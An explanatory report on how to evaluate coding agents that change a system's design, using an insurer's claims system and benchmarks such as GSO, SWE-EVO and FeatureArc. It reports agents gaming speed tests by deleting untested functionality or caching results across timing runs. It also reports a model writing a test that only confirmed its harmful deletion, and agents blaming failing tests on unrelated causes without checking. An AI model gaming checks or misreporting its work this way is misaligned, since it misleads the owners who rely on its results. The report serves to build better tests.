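A port or a rebuild should preserve a program's behaviour, but an owner who asks for a different design trade-off wants some of it to change. A design trade-off is a choice that improves one quality but worsens another. For example, keeping every customer record in memory makes searches fast but requires a larger machine. When the link between two of the insurer's offices fails, each office can either stop taking claims, which keeps the records consistent, or keep working with records that may be out of date, which keeps the system available. Handling requests in batches gets more of them done per second (higher throughput) but makes each one wait longer (higher latency). Letting staff redesign the claims form makes it more flexible but requires more code than a simple, fixed form.

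### Saving fifty writes at a time

Suppose the claims system's data store forces each write from memory onto the disk, which is called flushing, before confirming it. A flush takes 5 milliseconds, so the store handles 200 writes a second one at a time. If flushing 50 writes together takes no longer than flushing one, the store could handle up to 10,000 a second.

The agent then has to decide when the store confirms a write. If it confirms before the flush, staff hardly wait, but a crash can lose up to 50 confirmed writes, or nearly 100 if the store keeps accepting writes during a flush. If it confirms after the flush, a crash loses no confirmed writes, but each write waits for its batch. At 10,000 writes a second, a batch fills in 5 milliseconds, so the first write in it waits about 10 milliseconds in total. On a quiet evening with 20 writes a second, the batch would take about two and a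 half seconds to fill.

A time limit on the wait would help the evening staff but could slow down the overnight calculations. Suppose the overnight program makes 720,000 writes and waits for each confirmation before sending the next write. With the old store, each write takes 5 milliseconds and the job takes an hour. If the new store waits 10 milliseconds for more writes before flushing, the program won't send any during that time, so each write takes 15 milliseconds and the job takes three hours. The agent can avoid this by having the store flush whatever has arrived as soon as the disk is free. The overnight job then still takes an hour, and batches still form on busy days because writes pile up during each flush.

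Confirming a write before it is on disk can do more damage. The claims system may tell the bank to pay as soon as the store confirms the payment record. If a crash then loses the record, the restarted system has no trace of the payment and may pay the claim again. The payment code doesn't mention the disk, but it works only if confirmed writes are permanent. The agent has to find every other routine that relies on the same guarantee. There may be dozens, so a small change to the store can affect the whole system.

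The original system is also no longer a complete standard of correctness. Treating every difference from it as a fault, as when testing a port, would reject a good solution, but ignoring timing and crashes would miss the most serious faults. The owner therefore has to write down before the run which behaviour may change and by how much. The original remains the standard for everything else.

### Setting the pass lines

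For the data store, the list might look like this, with invented figures.

| What the tester measures | How | Original | Pass line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Throughput | Many users write at once for an hour | 200 writes a second | At least 4,000 |
| Delay | Time to confirmation at 4,000 writes a second | 5 ms for a single write on an idle store | 99 percent within 15 ms |
| Loss | 300 forced crashes at random moments | No confirmed writes | No confirmed writes |
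| Overnight job | 720,000 writes in sequence | 60 minutes | At most 65 minutes |
| Everything else | Recorded checks and replay | Reference | Same results |

The minimum throughput should be based on what the owner needs. If the insurer's busiest hour brings 3,000 writes a second, a minimum of 4,000 leaves a margin, and the theoretical limit of 10,000 suggests that it is attainable. An owner who can tolerate some loss might instead allow up to 50 lost writes per crash, provided none is a payment. The agent could then build a store that confirms payments only after they are durably saved but confirms less important records before they are.

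The new system has to meet every requirement in the same build and with the same settings. Otherwise the agent could add a switch that makes the system confirm writes early for the throughput test and flush every write for the crash test.

To test crashes, the tester has to cut the power or use a simulated disk that discards everything not yet flushed. Stopping the store's program is too mild a test, because the operating system may still write the data it has already received to disk. A second machine keeps a list of the confirmed writes, and the tester checks for each one after the restart. If 300 crashes lose nothing, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 1 percent on the share of crashes that lose data.

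### Making real projects faster

The nearest benchmarks ask agents to speed up existing projects and compare the speedup with an expert's. *GSO* (Shetty, Jain and colleagues, 2025) contains 102 tasks drawn from the histories of ten open-source projects. The agent gets the code as it stood before an expert sped it up, and a script to make faster. It succeeds if the results remain correct and it achieves at least 95 percent of the expert's speedup. The experts' changes average 108 lines.

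Each GSO task has several performance tests, and GSO combines their speedups with the harmonic mean, which keeps a large gain on one test from hiding a severe slowdown on another. If a change makes one test 1,000 times faster and another ten times slower, the geometric mean of the speedups is 10, which looks like a success. The harmonic mean is about 0.2, which indicates an overall slowdown.

*SWE-fficiency* (Ma, Hashemi and colleagues, 2025) has 498 tasks from nine Python libraries. An agent's score is its speedup divided by the expert's, so an agent that makes a program 1.2 times faster where the expert made it 5 times faster scores 0.24. The project's own tests check correctness, and the agent has to work out which of them matter. *SWE-Perf* (2025) has 140 tasks, names the functions to optimise, and measures speed with existing unit tests.

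No model passed 5 percent of GSO's tasks in May 2025. The newest GSO and SWE-fficiency scores come from *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026), an audit with data up to April 30, 2026.

| Model | GSO tasks passed | SWE-fficiency score | Median SWE-fficiency task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 41.2% | 0.155 | 1.006 |
| GPT-5.2 | 27.5% | 0.148 | 1.004 |
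| Claude Opus 4.5 | 26.5% | 0.225 | 0.986 |
| GPT-5 | 6.9% | 0.157 | 0.950 |

Ma and colleagues conclude from scores like those in the third column that agents achieve less than 0.23 of the expert speedup. But on the median task, the best models equalled the expert. The overall score is low because it is a harmonic mean, which a few very low scores can dominate. A patch that fails its tests counts as no speedup, so if the expert made the code 1,000 times faster, the agent scores 0.001 on that task. If the agent matched the expert on the other 497 tasks, this one failure would reduce its overall score from 1 to 0.33. In the audit, the worst ten tasks accounted for between 58.5 and 82.8 percent of each model's score weight.

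The best agents of spring 2026 matched or beat the expert on about half the tasks and fell far behind on a few. One very slow operation can hold up a whole system, so a tester should report the worst results separately from the median.

The audit also reran the experts' changes on four types of cloud machine. Only 39 of GSO's 102 tasks, 411 of SWE-fficiency's 498 and 11 of SWE-Perf's 140 met their benchmark's validity rules in every run. SWE-Perf did worst because its median expert change altered the running time by 0.03 percent, far less than the normal variation between runs. Such variation would not hide an increase from 200 to 4,000 writes a second, but it might hide a 5 percent cut in memory use, so the tester should first measure the original several times on each kind of machine the owner uses.

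### Whole applications and hidden inputs

The newest results are in *Accelerate Bench* (Liu, Li and colleagues, November 2026), which has 32 tasks based on scientific programs, such as one that simulates airflow around a wing. The agent has no expert change to match. It has eight hours and may alter the algorithms, build settings and libraries. A separate program then checks and times its work, mostly on inputs the agent has not seen. The score for a correct program is the share of the original running time it saves, so one that runs twice as fast earns 0.5.

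Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 67.4 percent and made 23 of the 32 programs at least twice as fast. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 59.4 percent, with three runs counted as failures because its provider's safety system stopped them. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 49.2 percent and GPT-6 Astra scored 47.2 percent. The Claude and GPT models ran in different harnesses. Most agents had only one run per task, so the two-point gap between the GPT models means little. Across all 16 agents, 472 of 512 programs were correct, so the agents differed more in speedup than in correctness.

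Liu and colleagues also found that changes can depend heavily on each other. One change to a quantum computing simulator made it only 1.01 times faster alone, but 6.4 times faster once another change was in place. In a molecular simulation, the same source code ran anywhere from 0.29 to 2.12 times as fast as the original depending on build and runtime settings. Batching in the data store similarly gains almost nothing until many programs write at once. An agent that tries each change separately and keeps only those that help could therefore miss the design it needs.

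Some of the tasks check that a program can save its state and continue correctly in a new process. Of the checks, this is the closest to a crash test, but the new process starts from a completed save, whereas a power cut can happen halfway through one.

### Speed gained by giving something up

Agents sometimes speed up code by dropping something that the tests don't check. In November 2025 the GSO team reported, in *hungry hungry reward hackers and how we catch them*, that on average about 30 percent of a model's attempts used shortcuts of this or other kinds. About 18 percent of attempts used a shortcut and passed the correctness tests, but only 1 to 5 percent also reached the required speed. A language model judged which attempts used shortcuts, after the team had tuned it against hundreds of cases checked by hand. The team admits that it can be hard to say what counts as a shortcut.

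One model made a Python library create objects faster by deleting the code that recorded where each object's type was defined. The tests passed, but users could no longer save those objects to a file. The model had made a design trade-off nobody asked for, giving up a function for speed. The data store could have a similar fault if an agent reached 4,000 writes a second by confirming them early without telling the insurer.

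Caching, or storing a result for reuse, is harder to judge. While Ma and colleagues were building their benchmark, some agents computed an answer in the first timing run and reused it in the later ones, which the scoring program now rejects. But caching is also an ordinary way to trade memory for speed. It would help the insurer if staff opened the same claim twenty times a day, but would waste memory if they opened each claim once. A timing script that repeats one input can't distinguish these cases. The risk of rewarding wasteful caching is greater in SWE-fficiency than in GSO because, as *PerfAgent* (2026) explains, SWE-fficiency times the same script that the agent was given, while GSO measures speed with hidden tests. The tester should time the insurer's system on recorded requests, repeated as often as in real use, and measure memory during the same run.

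### What the speed benchmarks leave out

The GSO instructions that Epoch AI reproduces require the agent to keep the project "functionally equivalent to the original". Ma and colleagues excluded any expert change that edited the project's tests, to avoid changes in behaviour. Both rules make scoring more reliable, but they exclude a change like the insurer's, which deliberately alters what a user may observe.

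Shetty and colleagues write that optimisation often involves trade-offs, for example with memory use or ease of maintenance, that GSO's speedup measure does not capture. Ma and colleagues, who built SWE-fficiency, leave combined goals for memory and running time to later work. The audit recommends measuring several resources, since improving one can hurt another. A high score on either benchmark therefore shows that an agent can make code faster, but not that it can choose what to give up in return or find everything that relied on the old design.

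There is also some evidence that agents do worse when a change has to span more of the code. *FormulaCode* (2026), another benchmark of optimising large projects, found that agents were better at speeding up single functions than whole repositories. In SWE-fficiency, more than 68 percent of the experts' gains came from functions that the models never edited. Agents also tended to stop after their first measurable improvement. Many of the models tested are now old, and the Accelerate Bench results suggest that newer ones can speed up complete programs. But in those tasks, the agent could compare its output with a fixed reference, which the insurer's agent can do for only part of its work.

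### Splitting one program into services

A larger change of this kind splits one program into services, which are smaller programs that run separately and communicate over a network. A team can then update the payment service, for example, without changing the rest, but the whole system becomes more complicated. Researchers have worked on automating this split for years. Earlier tools used records of the program's execution or the dependencies between its parts to decide where to split it. *A Systematic Literature Review of Machine Learning Approaches for Migrating Monolithic Systems* (2025) surveys the field, and *MicroAgent* (2026) presents a framework in which several agents cooperate on the task.

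Splitting the program also means handling new kinds of failure. Inside one program, a call from the claims code to the payment code returns either an answer or an error. Over a network, the call may return nothing, and the claims code then cannot determine whether the payment went through. If it tries again, it may pay twice. The old program could also save a claim and its payment in a single step that succeeded or failed as a whole, but two services with separate databases need extra code to undo a half-finished step.

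Ordinary requests on a healthy network will rarely expose these faults, so the tester should cut the connection between the services at random moments and count payments made twice or left without a claim. To check that the owner gained the promised flexibility, the tester can request a small change to the payment rules and see whether anyone has to modify or restart the other services. An agent that only moved the old code into separate programs would probably fail this check, because those programs would still share the same tables and formats.

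### Building a test of the whole change

A tester can build the missing test from the system the owner already has. The instruction should state the qualities the owner wants and the limits on what may get worse, but not the design. If the instruction is "Handle 4,000 writes a second without losing a confirmed payment", the agent has to choose between batching, faster disks and several stores. "Flush 50 writes at a time" would tell it to use batching. The limits should also cover spending, or the agent may ask for more machines.

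The hidden tests should concentrate on code that relies on the old choice. Before the run, engineers who know the system list as many of these places as they can, such as the payment code that trusts every confirmation, and write a test for each that forces a failure. They will miss some, so the tester can ask the agent for its own list at delivery and compare the two. A dependency that the engineers found and the agent missed counts against the agent, even if the random crashes did not trigger it. If the agent found one that the engineers missed, the tester should confirm it on the original system and add it to the tests for the next run.

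The owner's limits are enough to set the pass mark, but an expert's version of the change would show whether a run failed because the agent was weak or because the limits were impossible to meet. If hiring an expert to make the whole change costs too much, an engineer can build a small prototype of the new store and measure its throughput and delay. If even the prototype can't reach 4,000 writes a second on the insurer's disks, the tester should change the limits before the agent starts.

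## Adding major functionality, release after release

Suppose the insurer wants customers to report damage from their phones, with photographs. The old system remains the standard for everything else. A tester can request this one addition and score it once, or make it the first of many requests, so that each release builds on code the agent wrote for earlier ones. An unnoticed mistake does limited harm in a single addition, but in a series it can spoil every later release that relies on it.

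### Single features

*FeatureBench* (2026) collects feature requests that an automated pipeline extracted from open-source projects. The agent gets a description of the feature and the interface the new code must provide. Some tasks require extending an existing codebase, and others require building the same functionality from scratch. Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, report that it has 200 tasks, with reference changes of 790 lines, about 24 times the SWE-bench average.

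*FeatureArc* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, October 2026) provides newer scores. It traces how 73 features grew in the histories of 53 Python, Go, TypeScript and Rust projects, and splits each feature into two to ten stages. The first stage is an ordinary single addition, and a typical stage changes 426 lines of source code. The ten agents passed 62.7 percent of the first stages on average, and Claude Opus 5.5 passed 83.6 percent. The best agent of late 2026 can therefore usually add a well-described feature of a few hundred lines. The insurer's request would be much vaguer than the descriptions in FeatureArc, which list acceptance criteria, function names and even error messages.

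### A whole release at once

A release combines many changes that have to fit together. *SWE-EVO* (Le, Pham and colleagues, 2025) has 48 tasks built from consecutive releases of seven Python projects. The agent receives the older version, the release note for the next one, and the text of any issues and pull requests the note links to. It has no internet access, and it must make every change in the note without breaking anything else.

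The developers changed an average of 611 lines in 20.9 files for each of these releases, compared with 33 lines in 1.7 files for a SWE-bench fix. An average of 874 tests check each result. About 81 of them fail before the change, and the rest check that existing functions still work.

Le and colleagues do not give the agent a list of steps, so it has to divide up the release itself. They considered giving it one pull request at a time, but thought this would be closer to repeated bug fixing.

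A release that is 90 percent finished counts as unresolved, so Le and colleagues added a measure of partial progress, the Fix Rate. For each task,

Fix Rate = (new tests passed) / (all new tests), if every old test still passes, and 0 otherwise.

Suppose a release has 80 new tests. An agent that passes 60 and breaks nothing scores 0.75, while one that passes all 80 but breaks a single old test scores 0. With the OpenHands harness, GPT-4.1 and gpt-oss-120b each resolved one of the 48 tasks, or 2.08 percent. GPT-4.1's average Fix Rate was 4.65 percent, but gpt-oss-120b's was also 2.08 percent, so it earned no partial credit on its other 47 tasks. A zero can mean that the agent achieved nothing or that it finished the release but broke one old function. A tester should therefore also report the number of new tests passed and the number of old tests broken.

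GPT-5.2 resolved 72.80 percent of the issues in SWE-bench Verified, the human-checked version of SWE-bench, but only 22.92 percent of the SWE-EVO tasks, or 11 of 48. The SWE-EVO paper first appeared in December 2025, and a revision from about March 2026 adds GPT-5.4, which resolved 12 tasks, or 25 percent. The larger size of the SWE-EVO tasks probably explains most of the drop, but differences in testing may also have contributed. The 72.80 percent comes from the SWE-bench website, where the model ran in a different harness. SWE-EVO also limited agents to 100 steps, which seems tight for a change to 21 files.

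The paper gives 25 percent as the best result, but its table lists GLM-4.7 at 39.58 percent and GLM-5 at 37.50 percent in the SWE-agent harness. In OpenHands, the same two models resolved 4.17 and 8.33 percent. Le and colleagues suggest that these models are sensitive to the harness. They also report that about 64 percent of the 48 tasks were not resolved by any combination of model and harness. That leaves about 17 resolved tasks, but GLM-4.7 would have resolved 19 by itself at 39.58 percent. Either the count omits the GLM runs or their scores are wrong, so neither 25 nor 40 percent is a safe figure for the best result. With only 48 tasks, the 95 percent interval around 25 percent is also wide, running from 14.9 to 38.8 percent.

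Releases with more changes seem to be much harder. The tasks that none of the tested models resolved averaged 14.84 linked pull requests, compared with 1.67 for the easiest group. These models are all several versions old now, and later ones would probably do better.

### Cutting a history into steps

To test an agent on a series of additions, researchers divide part of a real project's history into steps and make the agent build each step on its own code from the previous one.

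Each of the 100 tasks in SWE-CI, the benchmark of up to 20 rounds by Chen and colleagues, specifies only a starting version and a target version of the code, with an average of 71 commits (saved changes) between them. In every round, one agent reads the failing tests and writes up to five requirements, and another changes the code to meet them. Because the requirements depend on the current code, a regression in one round can lead to a requirement in the next.

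Progress after each round runs from −1 to 1. If the starting version passes n₀ tests, the target passes n* and the current code passes n, then

a = (n − n₀)/(n* − n₀) if n is at least n₀, and a = (n − n₀)/n₀ if it is lower.

If the starting code passes 200 tests and the target code passes 300, code that passes 250 scores 0.5 and code that passes 150 scores −0.25. The final measure, EvoScore, is a weighted average of the scores from each round, with weight γⁱ for round i. Suppose one agent scores 0.6 in each of four rounds and another scores 0.2, 0.4, 0.8 and 1.0. When γ is 1, both have an EvoScore of 0.6. When γ is 2, later rounds count more, so the second agent's EvoScore rises to 0.81 while the first's stays at 0.6. Chen and colleagues interpret strong late rounds as a sign of maintainable code, though an agent could also finish strongly because it is persistent.

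SWE-CI's instructions forbid the agent that changes the code from running tests, so the benchmark's high regression rates show how often agents break things when they can't test their changes. An agent working on the insurer's system could run as many tests as it needed and might do considerably better.

*SWE-Milestone* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) keeps more of the order in which the developers worked. It takes a stretch between releases from each of seven projects in five languages, and uses agents to group the commits into 98 milestones, each with a single development goal. A milestone depends on an earlier one if, for example, it changes lines written for the earlier one. Building and testing the code for every milestone then exposes dependencies the agents missed. The coding agent can start a milestone once it has finished everything the milestone depends on, and it keeps its code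 and conversation from one milestone to the next.

The score for a milestone is the harmonic mean of recall and precision. Recall is the share of new tests that the agent makes pass. Precision is (f + 1)/(f + b + 1), where f is the number of new tests it makes pass and b is the number of old tests it breaks. An average milestone has about 17 new tests and 6,218 old ones. If an agent passes all 17 new tests but breaks 100 old ones with one mistake in shared code, its recall is 1, its precision is 18/118, or about 0.15, and its score is about 0.26.

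BOBA-Bench, which Cuadron and Gupta published in November 2026, has 280 chains of 20 requests each, drawn from 140 Python projects. Each request starts a new conversation, so only the code carries over. Hidden tests run after every request, but the agent never sees the results, and the next request follows whether or not the last one succeeded. FeatureArc's agents don't see their test results either, but they keep the same conversation from one stage to the next.

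| Benchmark | Steps in a series | Size of a step | What carries over | Best published result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-CI (March 2026) | Up to 20 rounds | Up to five requirements | Code | Two models avoided regressions in over half of the tasks |
| SWE-Milestone (March 2026) | 9 to 23 milestones | 570 lines on average | Code and conversation | Average score of 38.03 |
| FeatureArc (October 2026) | 2 to 10 stages | 426 source lines (median) | Code and conversation | 49.3% of whole features |
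| BOBA-Bench (November 2026) | 20 requests | 73 lines (median) | Code | 66.7% of chains |

### Isolated and continuous scores

In SWE-Milestone, models scored over 80 percent when each milestone started from the developers' code. When they had to build on their own code, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 38.03 percent, and no model fully completed more than 13.37 percent of the milestones. On the machine-learning library scikit-learn, Claude Sonnet 4.6's score fell from 93.2 to 21.1 percent. Both settings average the scores over the same milestones, so the tasks can't explain the difference. Deng and colleagues found that agents kept adding new functions at a nearly steady rate, while their precision levelled off early. Some faults also prevented later milestones' tests from running.

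The newer FeatureArc results, from better models, show a similar fall. Claude Opus 5.5 passed 83.6 percent of first stages but completed only 49.3 percent of whole features, and the average for all ten agents fell from 62.7 to 28.5 percent. On features with five or more stages, 1.5 percent of runs succeeded. A quarter of the runs that passed the last stage failed the check of the whole feature, so testing only the latest addition would have missed some failures. The insurer's tester should therefore rerun the tests for the phone reports after every later release.

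In BOBA-Bench, agents completed an average of 95 percent of individual requests but only 51 percent of chains of requests. If 20 requests each had an independent 95 percent chance of success, all 20 would succeed only 36 percent of the time. The agents did better than that because failures cluster in the same difficult chains and agents repair some of them later. Claude Opus 5.5 completed 66.7 percent of chains and GPT-6 Astra 53.2 percent. The projects are small, with a median of 1,232 lines at the start of a chain, so these scores are weak evidence of how agents would perform on a system of 400,000 lines.

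### How errors accumulate

If each change has a 98% chance of leaving a system sound, and the changes are independent, the chance that fifty changes all do so is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%. If the chance per change is 99.9%, the chance for all fifty is about 95%. A test of single changes would hardly detect the difference between these two rates, but that difference determines whether a long series is likely to succeed.

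An agent that finds and repairs its own errors improves these odds. If 2 percent of changes introduce a fault, and the agent repairs a share d of those faults before the next change, the chance that fifty changes leave no fault is (1 − 0.02(1 − d))⁵⁰.

| Share of its own faults that the agent repairs | Chance that fifty changes leave no fault |
|---|---|
| 0% | 36% |
| 50% | 61% |
| 90% | 90% |
| 95% | 95% |

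An agent that repairs 95 percent of its faults does as well as one that makes only a twentieth as many.

Late repairs also help. Suppose each new change has a 2 percent chance of breaking a sound system and a 10 percent chance of fully repairing a faulty one. The chance s that the system is sound then settles where faults appear as often as they are repaired. At that point 0.02s = 0.1(1 − s), so s = 0.83, and it stays there however long the series continues. But this measures only the state at the end, and the insurer might have paid claims wrongly for several releases before then.

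BOBA-Bench provides real runs to compare with this arithmetic. Cuadron and Gupta found a failure rate of 3 to 6 percent per request, which did not fall as a chain progressed. At those rates, between 29 and 54 percent of 20-request chains would have no failures. Across the ten models, the actual share of chains in which every request succeeded and nothing ever broke ranged from 27.5 to 55.8 percent. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest share, equivalent to a success rate of about 97.1 percent per request. At that rate, only about 23 percent of 50-request chains would have no failures.

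However, an agent is more likely to fail a stage if it failed the one before. In FeatureArc, agents passed the new tests in 70.2 percent of the stages that followed a success and in 22.6 percent of those that followed a failure. The gap hardly narrowed when Wang and colleagues compared agents on the same stage of the same feature, so differences in difficulty between features explain little of it. They traced 72.9 percent of failed later stages at least partly to a defect from an earlier stage.

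### Whether agents notice their own errors

Agents correct many mistakes while they work on a request, and the hidden tests count only those that remain at submission. Agents rarely fix these later. In BOBA-Bench, they eventually repaired between 14 and 33 percent of the failing tests, depending on the model. In FeatureArc, they showed no sign of noticing an earlier failure in 94.9 percent of the stages that followed one. They noticed the failure in 50 stages and repaired it in 34 of those. Of the 525 runs with a failed stage, only 14 ended with a working feature.

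BOBA-Bench counts a test as repaired if it passes again for any reason, even if the agent fixed the fault by accident while working on the next request. FeatureArc instead measures whether the agent noticed the fault, which three language models judged from the records of the runs. A researcher who labelled 60 stages without seeing the models' answers agreed with them on 56.

Agents often dismiss failing tests. In 367 stages of FeatureArc, the agent's last test run failed, and in 321 of them the agent blamed an older or unrelated problem. In only 23 of those had it checked this explanation by running the same test on the code from before the stage. A harness could run this check automatically if it kept a copy of the code from the start of each release.

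A second agent is a poor substitute for such a check. Cuadron and Gupta gave ten models finished work to review, half of it wrong. Claude Opus 5.5 accepted 77 percent of the wrong implementations, while GPT-6 Astra rejected 58 percent of the correct ones. Letting the reviewers write and run their own tests hardly helped.

Outside information helps. When agents received a message that verification had failed and got one chance to repair the work, average completion in BOBA-Bench rose from 51 to 59 percent. In a separate trial with two models, one round that named the failing tests worked about as well as three rounds of the bare message. But with these repairs, the share of chains in which something broke also rose by 3 to 9 points. During the insurer's test, such a message should be logged as an intervention if a person sends it, but not if the harness generates it by comparing the new release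 with the old system.

How much that comparison would catch depends on how often agents break old functions, and the benchmarks appear to disagree about this. For nine of the ten models in BOBA-Bench, the most common cause of failure was breaking behaviour unrelated to the request. Wang and colleagues call regressions uncommon. Among FeatureArc runs in which every stage passed its own new tests, only 7.3 percent later lost some of that behaviour. But their features average 3.6 stages, and the risk accumulates over longer series. At the same rate per stage, about a third of 20-step series would lose some working behaviour, which is within the 23 to 43 percent that Cuadron and Gupta found.

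### Bad code or inherited failures

An agent might struggle late in a series of changes because its earlier code is hard to extend or because that code contains faults. Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, separated these explanations by giving agents the same task twice, once on the developers' code and once on the agent's own. They built 100 series of three changes from 50 Python projects and compared 1,996 pairs of runs.

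Agents solved the later tasks 5.6 percentage points less often on their own code, and the gap grew to 14.0 points when all earlier tests also had to pass. Two-thirds of the agent-written starting points already failed an earlier test, and only 1.9 percent of the tasks started from that failing code ended with every test passing. But where the agent's code passed all the earlier tests and hadn't already solved the next task, the disadvantage disappeared, and agents did 2.7 points better on their own code, with an interval from −0.5 to 6.1.

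Cuadron and Gupta reached nearly the same result with a different set of projects. They let agents retry each request until their code passed every test, then gave them the next request. For every model, the success rate on that next request was within 4 percentage points of the rate when starting from the developers' code, and it was 1 point lower on average. When an earlier failure had gone unnoticed, agents failed the next request 9 to 19 points more often than when they started from the developers' code.

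These results suggest that a tester should worry first about undetected faults, but the results don't show that agents' code stays easy to change for years. Pan and colleagues tested series of only three changes, in projects with a median of 1,744 lines, and poor structure may take much longer to cause trouble.

### The path the developers took

Replayed histories may reward agents for making the same design choices as the human developers. Suppose the developers of a claims system had stored each photograph inside the claim record. Later requests in the replay would extend that record, and their tests might depend on its names and layout. An agent that stored photographs separately would find those requests harder to implement, even if its design could handle far more customers. Histories also consist mostly of changes that somebody thought worth making and finished.

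Some benchmark designers have responded by not requiring agents to follow the developers' exact sequence of changes. SWE-EVO scores only the finished release, SWE-CI derives each requirement from the agent's current code, and SWE-Milestone lets agents take independent milestones in any order. Agents must still reach the developers' end result, because the developers' tests determine what counts as correct. SWE-Milestone also takes the dependencies between milestones largely from the developers' code, and a different design might have had different dependencies.

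Another answer is to check the instructions. Pan and colleagues had two outside reviewers confirm that no instruction prescribed the developers' implementation and that every hidden test checked behaviour the instruction required. The researchers also removed old tests when a later change deliberately replaced the behaviour they tested. Cuadron and Gupta had models write the requests from the tests instead of the developers' code. Models from three companies checked the requests, but no person has reviewed the final text.

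Some evidence suggests that the developers' choices still matter. When Cuadron and Gupta let agents see the tests for earlier requests, success on the next request rose by 4 to 5 points for the two models with a clean comparison. They attribute part of the gain to names and conventions that later tests assumed. However, Wang and colleagues examined 60 stages in which an agent passed its own tests but failed the hidden ones. In every one, the first expectation the agent missed was in the specifications or followed from them or from the existing code.

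The best evidence so far on whether later tasks favour the developers' design comes from comparing agents' work on their own code with their work on the developers' code. If the tasks strongly favoured the developers' design, agents would do clearly worse on their own code even when it passed every test, but they did hardly any worse. However, the comparisons included only code that passed the developers' tests, so they may have excluded the most unusual designs.

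A tester can avoid the problem by taking requests from the insurer's list of planned changes, which nobody has built yet. The requests should describe what staff and customers will see, and the tests should use only screens, files and messages, so that any internal design can pass. The agent should see one request at a time so that it can't design for the whole list in advance. This approach loses the main advantage of a replay, where the developers' own changes prove that every step is possible. If the agent fails, an engineer may have to build the feature to show that the request was fair.

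## Resolving technical debt and removing duplication

Removing technical debt should change nothing that the insurer's staff notice, so an agent that does nothing passes every behaviour test. The same is true of a port, but there the tester can also check that the old stack is gone. "Cleaner" has no such clear definition, so the tester has to measure either the structure of the code or whether later changes are cheaper and safer, which is what the owner wanted from the cleaning.

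### Four kinds of copy

Duplicated code is the easiest debt to count. Researchers divide it into four types, according to how far the copies have drifted apart.

| Type | How the copies differ | How a tool finds them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Only in spacing, layout and comments | Strip these out and compare the text |
| 2 | Also in names and fixed values | Replace each name and value with a placeholder, then compare |
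| 3 | Also in some added, missing or changed lines | Compare the text or grammatical structure and accept a partial match, say 70 percent |
| 4 | Different code with the same effect | Run both on the same inputs, or compare how data flows through them |

Tools find the first two types quickly and reliably. For type 3, tools set to a low similarity threshold report routines that merely look alike, while those set to a high one miss old copies that have changed a lot. No tool can determine for every pair of programs whether they do the same thing, so finding type 4 always involves some guesswork. Language models can help. In *Refactoring Codebases through Library Design*, Kovačič, Lee and colleagues (2025) had a model describe the code of 4,596 short programs and grouped programs with similar descriptions. Programs in these groups shared more techniques than programs grouped by the problems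 they solved.

The placeholders can hide deliberate differences. If one routine gives customers 30 days to report damage and another gives them 60, a type 2 search reports the routines as a match, although the law may require both limits.

### Better numbers without better code

The duplication share is the percentage of lines that have a copy elsewhere. An agent can lower it by merging copies, but also by rewriting them until the tool no longer detects them, which turns type 2 copies into type 4. It can also lower the share by adding original code, even if that code is unnecessary. If 20,000 of the insurer's 400,000 lines are duplicates, adding 100,000 such lines would reduce the share from 5 to 4 percent.

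Cyclomatic complexity is the number of decisions in a routine plus one. A high value usually means that the routine is hard to test. Orlanski, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *SlopCodeBench*, combine it with length to measure what they call structural erosion. Each routine has a mass,

mass = complexity × √(lines of code),

and erosion is the share of the program's total mass in routines with a complexity above 10. Suppose a program has one routine of 100 lines with a complexity of 28, and ten routines of 16 lines with a complexity of 3. The masses are 28 × 10 = 280 for the long routine and 10 × 3 × 4 = 120 for the others, so erosion is 280/400, or 0.7. If an agent cuts the long routine into three consecutive pieces with nine decisions each, every piece has a complexity of 10 and erosion falls to zero. A reader still has to follow all three pieces in order to understand any of them.

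Coupling measures how many other parts of the system each part relies on. An agent can lower it by merging two closely connected modules into one. It can also make the modules communicate through a shared table, so that neither refers to the other. The dependency remains but is harder to find.

Counts of code smells (signs of poor structure, such as very long routines) have similar limits. *When LLM-Generated Refactorings Ripple* (2026) concludes from earlier studies that removing smells does not by itself show that a program still behaves correctly or that its owner should accept the change. One of those studies found that removing one smell can introduce other quality problems.

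### Merging twelve routines

Suppose the claims system has twelve 40-line routines that calculate payments for twelve kinds of policy. Nine differ only in their names, and the other three are deliberately different.

| Policy | What its routine does differently | What reveals the loss of the difference |
|---|---|---|
| Boat | Subtracts the deductible after applying the policy limit, not before | Claims above the limit |
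| Business | Leaves out sales tax, which businesses reclaim | Replay of ordinary business claims |
| Farm | Adds a row to a table for the regulator | Comparison of stored data |

The copies take up 480 lines. A careful agent replaces them with one 60-line routine that has a setting for each difference, which saves 420 lines. A careless agent sees that nine of the twelve agree, assumes that the other three are mistakes and keeps a single 40-line version. This saves 440 lines, so the careless merge would score better on code size. It would probably score better on complexity too, since it has fewer branches.

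For example, a policyholder might lose $12,000 on a policy with a $10,000 limit and a $500 deductible. The ordinary routine subtracts the deductible first, gets $11,500 and pays the $10,000 limit. The boat routine applies the limit first, then subtracts the deductible and pays $9,500. After the careless merge, the insurer overpays boat owners by up to $500 whenever a loss exceeds the limit. Boat claims at or below the limit are still paid correctly, so a test suite will miss the fault unless it includes a boat loss above the limit.

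Code coverage can obscure the problem. In the original system, a test of one policy covers only one of the twelve copies. After the merge, the same test may run every line of the shared routine, so coverage looks complete even though eleven policies have no test. The tester should therefore measure coverage on the original system and add tests until they cover every copy. Before the run, the tester can also make the careless merge on a spare copy of the system and confirm that the hidden tests fail for all three policies.

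The agent's own tests may not catch its mistakes. *RepoClean* (Yuan, Zhou et al., 2026) describes a run in which the model Kimi deleted a method that the program still needed. Kimi then wrote a test that checked only that the method was gone. That test passed, but an existing test failed because it called the missing method.

The three differences might also be mistakes. Perhaps an engineer corrected nine copies years ago and missed the rest. The code may not show which explanation is right, so the agent keeps each difference and reports it, following the same rule as for old bugs in a port. After the careful merge, the owner can see three named exceptions that used to be hidden in 480 similar lines, a benefit that line counts don't measure.

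### Carrying out a refactoring that someone has chosen

*RefactorBench* (Gautam, Garg and colleagues, 2025) contains 100 refactoring tasks for nine Python projects that average 304,000 lines. A task might rename a function or move it to another file, and the reference solutions change 4.3 files on average. Each task comes with three alternative instructions, one vague, one short and one detailed. The tests examine the grammatical structure of the new code, and a task counts as solved only if every test passes.

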